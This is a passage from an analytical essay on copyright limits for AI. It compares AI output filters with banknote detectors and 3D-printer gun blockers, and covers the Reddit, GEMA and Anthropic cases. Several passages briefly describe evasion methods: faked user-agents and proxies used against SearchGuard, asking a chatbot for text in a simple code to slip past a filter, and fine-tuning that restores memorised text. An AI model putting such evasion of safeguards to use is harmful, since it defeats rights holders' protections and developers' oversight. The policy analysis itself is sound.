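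The court assumed for now that Reddit's allegations were true, without finding that they were. Reddit listed false user-agent strings among SerpApi's methods for getting past SearchGuard, along with proxy servers that hide where a request comes from. The court found it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented the protection directly, because it set the terms of the searches and ran them itself. That makes it harder for an AI company to put all the blame on the firm that supplies its pages.

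A California judge dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). According to Loeb & Loeb, Google had not explained what its licences with copyright owners allowed. Reddit had described specific terms that required Google to protect the posts, so the two decisions do not directly conflict.

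Masnick considers both suits an attack on the open web. Google built its own business on scraping, and Reddit's users own the copyright in what they write. SerpApi had taken the pages from Google, not Reddit, and had no contract with Google. The court in Reddit's case responded to the ownership point by noting that the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, and that Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts itself. It did not need to address Masnick's wider complaint about whether such a law is desirable.

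An ordinary server block, which refuses GPTBot by name, falls between a robots.txt file and a CAPTCHA in strength. A crawler that then calls itself Chrome does more than ignore a request, because it gives false information to get a page the server had refused it. But any crawler can claim any name, so a judge might decide that such a check does not "effectively" control access. Neither Ziff Davis's case nor Reddit's settles this question, although many site owners rely on these blocks.

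### The European code and Anthropic's promise

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary agreement backed by law, like the arrangement European officials chose for banknotes. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, and signing the code is one way to show that it has one. From August 2026 the Act gave the European Commission power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

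Signatories of the copyright chapter must adopt technical safeguards and forbid copyright-infringing uses in their terms of use. For an open-source model, which a provider cannot supervise after release, they tell users about the prohibition in the documentation.

The central banks gave every company the same working detector, whereas the code leaves developers to design their own safeguards. It requires these to be "appropriate and proportionate" but sets no limit on the length of copied passages or the rate of error that a regulator could check. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Llama 3.1 70B and Grok 3 were among the models that reproduced most of a *Harry Potter* novel in tests. Two of the companies that most need such safeguards therefore made no commitment under the copyright chapter, though both must still comply with the Act.

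Anthropic made a more specific promise after Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued it. They complained in October 2023 that Claude reproduced their songs' lyrics, and asked the court for an immediate order. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement on part of that request. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models, though it may change how they work as long as they remain effective.

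The agreement also lets the publishers report failures. Anthropic must then investigate and explain how it will deal with the problem, or why it will not, and the publishers can take a dispute back to the judge. Lawful users of Photoshop never had a formal way like this to complain about a limit's mistakes. But only the publishers can use the procedure, and they will report lyrics that got through. A critic whom Claude refuses to help with a short quotation has no similar procedure.

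The agreement did not cover the dispute over training. In March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued, partly because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer harm that money could not repair.

### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both in the model, which had memorised them, and in ChatGPT's answers. It also held OpenAI responsible for those answers, rejecting the argument that the user who typed the request had produced them. OpenAI could appeal.

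The same court ruled against Suno, the song generator, at the end of July 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported that Suno lost on most points, and Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported that it must pay damages. GEMA had chosen six songs as examples. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found infringement in the training, which took place in the United States, in the memorised songs inside the model, in offering the model to the public, and in the music it generated.

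The court accepted that a model does not store a song the way a recording does. It compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 file, which discard some of the original and still count as copies. It also heard evidence from research in which people recovered training data from models. Haviv and colleagues' objection to such experiments is much weaker when simply asking for a song's lyrics is enough to get them.

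The court also found that Suno had taken songs from YouTube by circumventing the site's download restrictions, so the company could not rely on exceptions that require lawful access. An American court might treat such restrictions much as the judge in Reddit's case treated SearchGuard.

These rulings reduce the legal value of an output filter. A filter that blocked every copied line would protect a developer against claims about the model's answers, but the model would still contain the memorised song, which is itself an infringement under the Munich ruling. The developer would have to license the song or keep it out of the model, which is difficult with popular songs.

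The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about models in November 2025, when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A developer that offers the same model with the same filter in London and Munich can therefore be liable for what the model has memorised only in Munich.

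## Arguments for and against using these cases as a model for AI

AI developers now have legal reasons to limit what their systems reproduce, but the law does not settle whether such limits do any good. Film companies, central banks and their critics argued about this long before today's chatbots existed.

### Stopping casual copying

Central banks call their banknote detector only one layer of protection, and Adobe admitted that people could get around it. The argument for such an imperfect limit is that most potential copiers are not determined. An error message delays a professional by a few minutes, but it may make a teenager give up. A limit that every expert can bypass can therefore still prevent most copying by amateurs.

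Television companies made a similar case. Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'* describes CGMS-A, a system that puts a flag in the hidden lines of an analogue picture to show whether a recorder may copy the programme. Bill Wall of Scientific Atlanta, which made cable boxes, said it "keeps honest people honest", but accepted that a pirate could build a recorder that ignored the flag. The cable network HBO wanted Congress to make every manufacturer obey the flag.

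Joe Born, who ran the recorder maker Neuros, replied in a letter to Congress that pirates already used much better tools, so the rule would mostly affect customers who were not pirates. He had a point, although he sold recorders that the bill would have outlawed. A limit prevents little copying by honest people or by pirates, so its benefit depends on how many others copy when it is easy and give up when it isn't. Nobody has counted them, and there is no sign in the counterfeiting statistics that a detector stops very many.

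Gaps in a restriction also help lawful users. Schoen (2003), in *General Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, points out that entertainment companies had answered complaints that copy protection blocked lawful copying by saying that people could still copy the picture from an analogue output, but were now asking manufacturers to close that output too. An imperfect limit is therefore easier to defend than a perfect one, provided that its supporters do not later use the gaps as a reason to tighten it.

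The argument from casual copying is stronger for AI than for money in one respect. People don't copy banknotes by accident, but someone who asks a chatbot for a short poem may receive another writer's lines without knowing it. That person has no reason to evade an output filter and would probably welcome one. For such users, the filter has to recognise copied lines but doesn't have to resist attempts to bypass it.

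### One copier can supply everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft researchers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, makes the best-known case against limits that some users can get around. It uses "darknet" to mean the networks and tools for sharing copied files. The paper assumes that a few users will always be able to copy any widely sold work, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them to one another. Under those conditions, one unprotected copy soon reaches everyone who wants it, however well the limit works on other people's machines.

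The film companies described the internet as an extremely fast way to spread illegal copies. Schoen argued that if they were right, stopping the average person from copying would do little to reduce the supply.

Suppose a million people try to copy a film and a limit stops 99.99% of them. About 100 still succeed, and one copy is enough to supply the darknet. Even if each person has only a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

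These conditions did not hold in Macrovision's first decade. Each generation of cassette copies was worse than the last, and people had to pass the copies on by hand. The conditions do not hold for banknotes today either. Someone has to print and spend every fake, so stopping one amateur prevents that amateur's notes. A scan shared online also normally keeps the note's watermark, so Photoshop should block it for the next person too.

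Text from a chatbot spreads as easily as a film file, but pirate libraries already hold the popular novels that models memorise best, and some developers took their training data from those libraries. Someone who wants a free copy of *Harry Potter* has quicker ways to get one than extracting it from a chatbot, so a filter that blocks the novel barely changes the supply. The darknet argument therefore removes one reason for output filters, keeping books from pirates, but leaves others, such as protecting users from accidental copying and preventing a company from selling other people's words in its answers.

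Biddle and his colleagues concluded that sellers had to compete with the darknet on convenience and price instead of adding more protection. Publishers who sell licences to AI companies are in a somewhat different position, because their customers are a few firms that they can find and sue.

### Why banknotes suited a detector

The table compares five kinds of protected things by the features that helped the banknote detector. "Yes" means the feature is present and makes a limit easier to build or defend.

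| | A small and fixed set of protected things | A mark added in advance | Little lawful reason to copy | Few toolmakers | A tool its user cannot easily alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but some free editors stay out | Copiers yes, computers no |
| Films on tape | No, but studios chose which to protect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but a separate box could clean the signal |
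| Web pages | No | Partly: robots.txt states a wish | No | No | No: operators write their own crawlers |
| Exact text | No | No | No | Yes for leading AI services | Yes on a company's computers, no with open weights |
| Artistic style | No | No | No | Yes for leading AI services | Yes on a company's computers, no with open weights |

The designer of a detector can know what it has to recognise if the set of protected things is small and fixed. Each central bank issues a handful of banknote denominations and replaces the designs every few years. But there are millions of books, and people write more text every day, which copyright protects as soon as it is written. Styles are even harder to detect, because nobody can list them or say where one ends.

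If a mark is added in advance, a detector only has to check for the mark rather than judge the content. However, the owner of the work must control how it is first released. A central bank prints every genuine note, but a novelist cannot add a mark to copies that readers already have, and a plain text file can carry one only in its words. Website owners can set a rule before a crawler arrives, but the rule no longer applies when somebody copies the page to another site.

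Refusing to copy something harms few people when there is little lawful reason to copy it. This is true of banknotes, which only a small minority, such as advertisers and teachers, have good reason to reproduce. By contrast, people often quote books, edit their own manuscripts and reproduce works whose copyright has expired. Copyright law also lets anyone imitate a style, so every refusal based on style alone is a false positive under that law.

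Persuasion can work when there are few toolmakers. The central banks could reach most users of image software by talking to a small number of companies. Anyone can write a crawler, which is one reason the custom programmers adopted in 1994 no longer covers all crawlers. A few large companies own the leading chatbots, so AI resembles image software in this respect, at least for people who use the best-known products.

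A restriction on a tool lasts after the sale if users cannot easily alter the tool. Few office workers would reprogram a photocopier, but computer owners can install an older or different program.

Banknotes fit all five features well, though free editors and personal computers are weak points. Exact text fits only the last two well, and only when a company runs the model itself.

### 3D printers and gun parts

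American campaigners against gun violence are now trying to apply the banknote model to 3D printers, which build solid objects in thin layers, usually of plastic. A program called a slicer turns a design into instructions for the printer. Veilleux-Lepage (2024) suggested in *Blocking the Blueprint* that commercial slicers could refuse known gun designs, as Photoshop refuses images of banknotes.

*Printing Violence* (2025), by the gun-control group Everytown, proposed industry-wide gun detection in slicers and 3D printers. "There is precedent for this," it argued, citing the printing industry's measures against counterfeit money. The problem of printed guns is growing from a small base. About two dozen police departments recovered a little over 30 of them in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons*, an Associated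 Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer.

Washington State lawmakers took up the idea in a bill described by Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*. The bill allowed for detection errors, since a detector need not have "a perfect success rate", but it required blocking features that cannot be "defeated by a user with significant technical skill". Selling a printer without those features would carry a penalty of up to five years in prison.

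California's bill, AB 2047, was more careful. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version told the state's Department of Justice to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and barred it from requiring blockers to catch every gun file. The bill exempted printers sold only to certain industries, including film-prop studios, and made it a crime to disable the blocker in order to make guns. Neither the central banks nor the EU's code for AI models sets acceptable error rates, so the printer bill is the better model on this point.

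Critics dispute the banknote comparison. EFF replied that "Firearms aren't a highly specific design like paper currency", because countless shapes can do the few mechanical jobs a gun requires. Fabbaloo (2011), a 3D printing news site, had already predicted that somebody would try copier-style blocking on 3D printers and that it would fail for this reason. Everytown cites a study that found more than 1,000 different gun design files online, and designers keep modifying them.

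Supporters answer that a detector can compare shapes instead of exact files. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that develops such technology, told the Associated Press that "Geometric search is mature" (Lieb 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*). He has a commercial interest in that claim, and a detector must also distinguish gun parts from harmless objects with similar shapes. Rory Mir of EFF gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part used to turn a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Looser matching catches more altered gun parts but also flags more harmless objects. The same trade-off applies to AI output filters that try to catch reworded text.

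Gun parts fit the table's five features much less well than money does. Their designs vary without limit and carry no mark. Veilleux-Lepage concedes that adding something like the banknote circles to the files is unlikely to work, since the people who write the files would have to add it. Many slicers are open source, and hobbyists can build a printer from parts. Only the lawful-use feature helps supporters a little, because California already forbids people to make guns without a licence, but it hardly helps the owner of the wall hook.

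New York and California have legislated anyway. New York's governor signed a law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. A panel of experts will draw up the standard, and Lieb reports that printers will not need blockers until 2029, or later if the panel finds the technology is not ready. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) announced the signing of a package of gun laws, including AB 2047, in late September.

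By then California's legislators had rewritten the bill. It now requires blockers only if ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, issues a standard for them. If ASTM has not done so by 1 July 2029, the Department of Justice can stop checking, according to CalMatters. Machines that people already own are exempt.

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which would leave the law without effect. That prediction may be too strong, since ASTM could publish a weak standard. But in late 2026 neither state's law yet makes a printer refuse anything. Central banks, by contrast, had a detector working in Photoshop while European officials were still considering a law.

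### Control over the whole machine

Bruce Schneier, the security expert who had praised Photoshop's banknote detector, rejected the plan for 3D printers in February 2026. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) calls it the same problem as software locks on films and music, "trying to prevent general-purpose computers from doing specific things", and credits the argument to a 2011 talk by the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow.

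Doctorow argued that a computer can run any program someone can write, and that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those a government or film studio dislikes. Manufacturers can only offer an ordinary computer with extra software that monitors what the owner does and intervenes. Since the owner would remove that software, its maker has to hide it or stop the owner from changing it, so a rule against one kind of copying ends up giving someone else control of the whole machine.

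One design suggested in California's June bill limited each 3D printer to a single approved slicer, which could be the manufacturer's own. The reason was that a printer that accepts instructions from any slicer will also accept them from one without a detector. The aim was to stop people printing guns, but the limit also prevented customers from choosing their software for printing a door handle. The bill did tell officials to consider designs that would work with open-source software, provided that these were just as hard to defeat. That condition is difficult to meet when anyone may edit the code.

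Schoen describes how someone can evade a watermark detector by inverting the brightness of a protected film before it reaches the recorder and reversing the change afterwards. Improving the watermark does not help, because the detector never receives a recognisable picture. A chatbot user could try something similar by asking for a passage in a simple code and decoding it themselves. The developer could block coded text, but this would also block puzzles and lawful experiments.

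Photoshop is the best counterexample to Doctorow's argument. Its detector has blocked images of banknotes for more than twenty years without taking over anyone's computer, because it restricts only one program and the owner can use another. Doctorow's argument applies when a lawmaker wants a limit that nobody can avoid, whereas the central banks accepted a limit that people can avoid. Schneier's two opinions are consistent if the difference between a voluntary check in one program and a compulsory check in every machine matters as much as it seems to.

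Supporters of limits therefore cannot freely combine these arguments. Doctorow's argument has little force against someone who defends an imperfect filter because it stops casual copying. But making the filter stop experts too would require control over what people run on their own computers.

### Limits that spread

Critics of the printer laws fear, as Adobe's customers did in 2004, that a limit will spread beyond its original purpose. EFF warns that New York's plan, as of April 2026, contained nothing to prevent officials from using the blocking system against lawful speech. It adds that established manufacturers could use approved software to lock in customers and shut out new competitors.

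The older limits offer little evidence of this kind of spread. Adobe still describes its detector as a check for banknotes, and Congress limited its rule on Macrovision's signals to analogue recorders. This may be partly because a detector that looks for one watermark cannot recognise a film or a face, so covering those would mean building another detector.

That restraint disappears when the detector works from a list. The June version of AB 2047 required regular updates to the set of forbidden designs, and adding a spare part that a car maker would prefer to sell itself is as easy as adding a gun. AI filters are at least as flexible, since a developer can instruct a model in one sentence to refuse another subject, without adding a component that customers would see. The fear that restrictions will spread is therefore better founded for AI than it was for Photoshop, even though Photoshop's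 record is reassuring.

Campaigners cited the voluntary banknote detection built into machines to argue for compulsory limits on making guns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called a limiting device on machines that can make much more than firearms "a new step". Even if supporters of a limit promise how they will use it, they can't control who later cites it as a precedent.

Limits on hardware also spread beyond the places that impose them. EFF and Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* both expect manufacturers to build the same 3D printer for all markets once large states require a blocker. An AI service can more easily apply a filter in Munich but not in London, although a company may still find a single worldwide rule cheaper.

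### AI services and open-weight models

Limits are easier to enforce in an AI service that runs on the company's own computers than they were in Photoshop, because the user never holds the program and so cannot delete the filter or keep an old version without one. The company can also correct a mistake for every customer on the same day. Doctorow's objection applies much less here, because the machine belongs to the company and the user's own computer is not restricted. However, the company can read every request. Mir raised the same concern about printers that would send people's designs to an online checker.

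Such a service still lacks the features that concern the protected works, but it could gain one of them by narrowing the task. If rights holders registered particular books or songs, and the filter blocked only long exact matches with those, the set of protected works would be limited and known, as it is for banknotes. The filter would not need to recognise every copyrighted work or judge whether a retelling goes too far. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers is a small step in this direction. Developers could also publish how often the filter refuses lawful requests and let critics or teachers appeal refusals, neither of which the central banks offered.

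Such a register could not work for style, because a filter would have no fixed text or picture to match. A company may still decline to imitate living artists, but banknote detection is not a precedent for that.

The banknote arrangement is hardest to copy for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights chooses which software to run around them, so leaving out the output filter takes no skill. Veilleux-Lepage similarly thought that adding a block to open-source slicers could be difficult or even impossible without a law. Even a law would bind only those who distribute the software with the block in place, and others could edit it out. Training a model to refuse lasts longer because the refusal is in the weights, but fine-tuning brought back much of the memorised text in the experiments on Llama.

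With AI, the darknet argument applies to the tool instead of the book. Once one developer releases a capable model without limits, no later rule can recall the copies. Limits hold best when the developer applies them before release, by removing duplicates from the training data or leaving works out of it.

Even if a developer leaves a book out of the training data, users can train the model on it themselves. This hardly matters for exact text, since anyone who can do it already has the book. It matters much more for style, because someone with a few dozen pictures by one artist can teach an open model to make any number of new pictures in that style. Leaving works out therefore protects less against imitation, which worries many artists most, than against the copying that copyright law clearly covers.

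Filters on commercial chatbots can still be useful when people can download unfiltered models, although some conclude that this makes the filters pointless. They are nearly pointless against someone set on extracting a novel. But most Photoshop users stayed with the program they knew, even though they could always download GIMP. Someone who receives a stranger's poem by accident will not go looking for another model, so only the filter on the one they are using can help them.
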